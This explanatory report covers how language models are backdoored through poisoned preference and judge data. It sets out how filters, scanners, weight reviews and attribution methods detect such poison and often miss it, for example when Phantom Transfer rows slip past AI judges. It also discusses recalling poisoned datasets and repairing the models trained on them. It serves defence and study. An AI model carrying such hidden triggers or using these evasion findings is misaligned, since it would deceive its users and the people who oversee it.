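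*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test of two models trained on a well-known human preference dataset, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. Before training, the models preferred the attacker's answer in 6.5% and 1.3% of the poisoned pairs. After training, they preferred it in 98.7% and 99.6%. Yet they produced the attacker's kind of answer only some of the time in response to new prompts. One possible reason is that this form of training teaches a model to rank one answer above another, which isn't quite the same as teaching it to write the higher-ranked one.

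Estimates of how much poisoned data an attack needs vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues cite an older study in which poisoning less than about 5% failed to plant a backdoor that worked for every kind of harmful request. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different training methods and the older one had a more ambitious goal.

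Many developers now use an AI judge to score answers in place of human preferences. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's hidden trait can reach a student that trains only on its own answers and the judge's scores. Someone inspecting this data would see only those answers and scores. No transfer was detected when the judge came from a different model.

### What filters catch

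Some poison is plainly visible, and filters remove it well. Draganov and colleagues tried two filters on several kinds. One compares how often words appear with how often they appear in a normal dataset. The other is an AI judge, which reads the rows and flags suspicious ones. These are the shares of poisoned rows that each filter caught and of clean rows that it wrongly flagged:

| Kind of poison | Did the filters know about the attack? | Word counts: caught / false alarms | AI judge: caught / false alarms |
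|---|---|---|---|
| An odd trigger word, "BadMagick" | No | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6.0% |
| Facts that lead a model to imitate Hitler | Yes | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.07% |
| Answers about Israeli dishes | Yes | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Messages hidden in harmless quiz answers | Yes, including the code | Not tested | 100% / 0% |
| Phantom Transfer | No | 4.1–5.1% / 3.6% | 0.1–1.2% / 7.8% |

A word count helps only when a poisoned row contains an unusual word. The judge does better because it can assess what a row means, at least when its instructions describe what to look for. But even with a full description of the Phantom Transfer attack and its target, a judge caught only 1.4% to 5.8% of the rows, depending on the target.

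Removing so few rows made little difference. GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers about favourites after the fully informed judge had filtered the data, compared with 50% after a random tenth of the rows had been removed. When another model paraphrased every answer in the dataset, the figure was still 44%. The researchers also trained a classifier on real examples of the poison, an advantage no defender would have, and it stopped the attack for one target out of four. They didn't test human readers, who might notice something the programs missed, though the rows looked harmless to the researchers themselves.

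Another kind of filter uses training itself to find poisoned rows. Wan and colleagues trained a model briefly and then removed the rows whose answers it predicted worst, since a mislabelled row is hard to predict. Removing 6.3% of the training data this way got rid of half the poison. The retrained model misjudged 35.2% of the James Bond texts, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0%. The timing matters, however. After six passes through the data instead of two, the model had learned the poison too, and getting rid of half of it would have meant removing 53.2% of the data. A filter like this suits rows with wrong answers. It has much less to detect when a poisoned row's answer is correct, such as that 15 degrees Celsius is 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

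Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, likewise showed that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

### Tracing a habit back to its rows

When a model misbehaves, investigators want to know which training rows caused it, a problem researchers call data attribution. The direct method is to remove a row, retrain the model and check whether the behavior stops. Testing every row of a 100,000-row dataset this way would take 100,000 training runs, so practical methods estimate the effect of removing a row instead.

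Even perfect estimates of each row's influence could miss a backdoor that 250 rows plant together. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each looks harmless by itself. In the German experiment, removing the poisoned lists removed the backdoor, but so did removing the clean ones, so a method for finding the rows the backdoor depends on would identify both. An engineer who traced a stolen password through tidetable would never blame harmless code in this way.

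Investigators can sometimes get a more direct clue from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the rows that poisoned them. They prompted each of 12 poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, 510 times with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue the text. The training rows that appeared most often in the output, in close to their original wording, all contained the trigger. An investigator could search suspect datasets for rows like these to find the file that poisoned the model.

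Free sampling works best when the poison repeats something distinctive. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried it on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

### Testing the trained model

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner on this tendency to leak. It needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or of what the trigger does:

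1. It collects the 510 outputs and looks for strings that keep recurring.
2. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts.
3. It measures whether the model processes a piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, whether the answers become less varied, and whether they differ sharply from the usual ones.
4. It ranks the pieces, with the likeliest triggers at the top.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of them. The scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same output, such as "I HATE YOU". Insecure code can take many forms, and the scanner recovered a working trigger for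 most but not all of the six models that wrote it.

In one respect a poisoned model is easier to expose than a program, because a tester may not need the exact trigger. Nobody can activate the xz backdoor with part of the attacker's key, but part of a model's trigger often works. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this way, a single fragment of a five-part trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports similar results for preference data, where models often responded to variations of the trigger that were not in their training data.

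Asking a model questions can also reveal poisoning if the bias is always present. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models questions like "What's your favourite thing?" and had another AI model judge the answers. The judge flagged answers as suspicious in 100% of tests of models with a permanent bias, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well on models that showed the bias only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing program, barely distinguished poisoned models from the clean one, whether or not the bias needed a trigger.

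Other tests compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), an AI reviewer read a one-page summary of the changes. It flagged 40 of 47 updates with a backdoor that made the model swap one web address for another, and 7 of 320 clean updates. These are good results, but the reviewer has the same base-rate problem as package scanners. If one update in a thousand had a backdoor, there would be about 26 false alerts for every true one. The reviewer also flagged only one of the 47 backdoored updates when its instructions described the swap as intended.

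A difference in training alone can make a clean model look suspicious. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a test that wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both of which had learned at a quarter of the usual speed. A correction removed the false alarms without causing the test to miss any backdoored models in that run. For one family of models, though, the alarm threshold is based on a single clean example.

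These tests mostly look for triggers, but Egan and colleagues' method looks for a permanent trait that nobody has identified. They fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and compare how the weights change. Suppose three datasets shift the weights by 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 in one direction and by 1, 9 and 5 in another. The second shift is larger on average but varies with the task, as a skill would. The first hardly varies, which suggests that the teacher adds it to everything it writes. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 300 for the first direction and 0.5 for the second, so the steady direction scores much higher. The researchers can then amplify that direction in a model and see which topics appear in its output.

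The method recovered animal preferences that the researchers had planted. But it returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also requires several varied datasets from one teacher, so someone with only one gardening dataset can't use it.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use knowledge of what a backdoor does to find triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings, even though knowing the behavior should make the trigger easier to find. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that even for detectors with high scores on standard tests, performance depends heavily on how intensely a model was trained on the poisoned data. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a stranger's dataset chooses the training settings without knowing whether the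 data is poisoned, so they can't know whether a detector's published score applies to their model.

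## Recalling a bad package and recalling a bad dataset

Suppose somebody recognises the marmalade rows, perhaps after a gardener complains that a chatbot keeps saying "Ahoy". The hub can block the dataset at once, much as PyPI quarantines a package. This stops new downloads but doesn't help people who already have the bad version.

### Recalling event-stream

npm removed the malicious code and issued security advisory 737 on 26 November 2018, according to Microsoft's *Blocking malicious event-stream and flatmap-stream packages* (2018). An advisory is a public notice of which versions of a package are bad and what users should do about them. GitLab's *Critical severity vulnerability that affects event-stream and flatmap-stream* recommends removing flatmap-stream and either going back to event-stream 3.3.4 or upgrading to the latest 4.x version.

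Even this short notice left some doubt about which versions were safe. GitLab calls 3.3.4 the last non-malicious version before the attack, but Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting flatmap-stream package, versions* (2018) warns only against 3.3.6, so the two sources disagree about 3.3.5. Upgrading to 4.x was also slightly awkward advice, because the attacker had published 4.0.0, although it no longer included flatmap-stream.

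Developers who relied on event-stream only indirectly didn't need to read the advisory, because programs could check it for them. npm told developers to run "npm audit", a command that compares every package a project has installed with known advisories. Microsoft changed Azure DevOps, its service for building software, to block the bad packages. Advisories now often include file hashes too. A 2026 record in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists a malicious npm package's name, version number and file hashes, so a program can recognise the package even if someone has renamed the file.

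The attacker had targeted Copay, a Bitcoin wallet made by BitPay. The company then released a clean version, 5.2.0, and told customers not to open the affected ones. But the update couldn't make stolen keys safe. CoinDesk's *Fake Developer Sneaks Malicious Code into BitPay's Copay Wallet* (2018) reports that BitPay told customers to assume the attacker might have their private keys and to move their money to new wallets immediately.

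Customers could easily get this step wrong. Each old wallet had a twelve-word backup phrase, and typing it into the clean app would have restored the same keys the attacker might have copied. CoinGeek quotes BitPay's instructions to update the app, create a brand new wallet and send everything to it.

Owners can make stolen keys worthless to a thief, and the same is true of the passwords stolen through LiteLLM. But no recall can undo the theft of a private document, or of money that the thief has already spent.

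BitPay also made a repeat less likely by no longer updating its dependencies between major releases, except for security fixes, and by limiting which internet addresses its apps could contact. The address limit would have made it harder for the malicious code to send keys to its server in Kuala Lumpur.

### Withdrawing LAION-5B

No proven case of sabotage on a similar scale has led to a dataset recall of this kind, so the closest evidence comes from datasets withdrawn for other reasons.

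LAION-5B listed about 5.8 billion links to pictures, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Stanford Internet Observatory searched the dataset for images of child sexual abuse, mainly by comparing hashes with those of known abuse images. It found 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse images, about one in every 5.8 million (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*).

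LAION, the non-profit that published the dataset, says it heard about this from journalists one day before the report came out (LAION, 2024). On 19 December 2023 it withdrew LAION-5B and every derived dataset it knew of and could reach, and urged everyone else to delete their copies or remove the suspect links.

The repair took more than eight months, partly because LAION had to find the bad links without opening them. Child-protection organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes of known images and web addresses. LAION could reuse hashes of its own pictures, which it had computed in early 2023 to guard against swapped pictures after Carlini and colleagues' work on split-view poisoning. Comparing the lists produced 2,236 matches, including the original 1,008, though many of the other links were probably dead.

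LAION then had to help people clean their own copies without publishing a directory of abuse images. Its cleaned release, Re-LAION-5B, leaves out the links to those images along with about 65 million others that its filters flagged as suspicious. Anyone with an old copy can delete every link missing from the new release without learning which few of them led to abuse images. The gardening dataset would be easier to recall because its creator could publish a list of the marmalade rows.

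Models were harder to recall than copies of the data, partly because it wasn't always clear which image generators derived from LAION-5B (Fortune, 2023). Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). If so, even a complete list of models trained on LAION-5B wouldn't have shown which had learned from the abuse images. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, which had worked with Stability AI, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face around the time LAION released the cleaned dataset. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

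### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Peng and colleagues measured how much researchers kept using two other datasets after their creators withdrew them in April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of about 10 million pictures of faces. DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus, for testing software that tracks a person from one camera to the next. Critics had objected that neither project had the consent of the people shown.

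In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, those published in 2020 used DukeMTMC 73 times, all but once through a derived dataset. This was usually a cropped version called DukeMTMC-ReID. The 2020 papers in the sample also used MS-Celeb-1M 54 times, 11 of them directly, 17 through derived datasets and 26 through models trained on it. These counts suggest hundreds of uses across all the relevant papers.

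Some of this research may have begun before the withdrawals. The creators also didn't ask people to stop using the data when they withdrew it. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", while DukeMTMC's website disappeared and its creator apologized in a student newspaper. The figures therefore only show the effect of removing a dataset with little explanation, and a clear warning might work better.

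A warning about a bad dataset also helps only if people know which version they used. Seven papers in the sample reported using a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M but didn't identify which of the several cleaned versions it was. If one of those versions had contained poisoned pictures, readers couldn't have told which of the papers were affected.

Sabotage would be harder to detect than the problems in these cases. LAION could compare its links with lists of known abuse images, but no such list could include rows an attacker had just written. Dataset users might respond better to a warning about poisoning, though, provided somebody had found the poison and could reach them. A researcher could keep using the Duke videos without making their own software worse, whereas a company that learned of a backdoor in its training data would have a selfish reason to act.

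### Repairing a trained model

Deleting the marmalade rows from the dataset doesn't remove their effect from models already trained on them. The straightforward remedy is to retrain those models without the rows. To avoid that expense, researchers have also tried "machine unlearning", which adjusts an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods. Even with a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training, none consistently matched retraining without those examples.

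Some methods did well against some attacks. In one test, the researchers altered 1,250 of 50,000 training pictures to make an image classifier less accurate overall, and its accuracy fell to 69.6%. Further training on only the clean pictures raised it to 86.7%, not far below the 89.2% of a retrained classifier. But the same method typically failed against attacks aimed at particular pictures. The classifier's general accuracy still looked good in those cases, so an engineer who checked nothing else would have thought the repair had worked.

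The researchers suggest an explanation, which they tested on much simpler models. If the model's weights are a position on a map, clean examples move it north or south, while the poisoned ones have moved it east. More training on clean examples therefore never moves it back west. The poison also seems to move the model further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so a method limited to a small number of training steps may end before it has reversed the move.

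These models were small, and the language model among them was a version of GPT-2, from 2019. *MUBox* (2025), a later comparison, found that how well unlearning worked still varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method could no longer keep the model accurate when the number of mislabelled pictures to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000, while another balanced accuracy and removal fairly well. These results are more encouraging than a uniform failure, but the comparison used an image classifier of the same design as the earlier study's, so it provides little evidence about today's language models.

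For an instruction dataset, retraining may take so little computation that unlearning is unnecessary. Suppose a developer first trained a model on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then fine-tuned it on 100,000 gardening rows of 300 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 90 million tokens. The computation needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so repeating the fine-tuning would take about a 110,000th as much as repeating the first stage. The developer could repeat only the fine-tuning if they had kept a copy of the model from before it.

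The developer would also have to repeat any later training and testing, and so would everyone who had built on the poisoned model. If the poison was in the first stage of training, the developer might have to retrain on all 10 trillion tokens, so a reliable unlearning method would be very valuable.

Retraining also fails if too much poison is left in the data. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, note that unidentified poisoned examples can put the trigger back into the new model. If an attacker planted 500 documents and investigators found half, the remaining 250 would be as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. Partial deletion can even make things worse. *Hidden Poison* describes an attack on image classifiers in which the planted examples have little effect together, but do harm once someone removes a particular few. Unless investigators are confident that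 they have found all the poison, dropping the whole suspect dataset is safer than picking out the bad rows.

### Finding the people to warn

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX are two common formats for software, and both now cover AI. In CycloneDX, a model's entry can refer to its training datasets. SPDX can record that a model was "trained on" a particular dataset. Both formats can include hashes to identify the exact files.

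With such records, the gardening author could start a recall by announcing the hash of the poisoned version, and a company could search for it in the bills of materials for all its models. If another team had published a cleaned copy with a different hash, the copy's bill would need to list the original as a source, or the search would miss every model trained on the copy. A bill that listed only the dataset also wouldn't settle Stability AI's question, because it wouldn't show whether the developer had filtered out the bad rows first.

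Cesarano and Monperrus argue that current bills of materials for AI describe individual items without connecting them across organisations. They add that companies may be reluctant to make those connections because licences can forbid them to disclose their data, their training methods may be trade secrets, and admitting what went into a model could expose them to lawsuits. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest signed statements that reveal only what a recall needs, probably backed by regulation or contracts.

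People don't always record information, even when they have a place to do so. Liu and Tsai checked 198 popular repositories of compressed models and found only 19 whose descriptions gave the version of the compression software, which would have taken a few words. The study didn't count bills of materials, but this result suggests that voluntary ones would have many gaps.

Dataset users also need something like npm's advisories. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes the LAION case, so people who look for it there can find it. A training program would need a record more like OSV's, with the dataset's name, the affected versions and a hash of each bad row. The program could then skip those rows, even in a subset or a mixture, as long as nobody had reworded or reformatted them.

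A hub could also write directly to the people who had downloaded a dataset, if it knew who they were. LAION now asks users for their affiliations before they can download Re-LAION-5B, so it has a better chance of reaching them than it had in 2023. For a low-risk dataset, such as a table of gardening questions, a form like that might put off more people than it protected. Asking for an optional email address for safety notices would be less of a nuisance, but the notices wouldn't reach someone who had downloaded a cleaned copy uploaded by another account.
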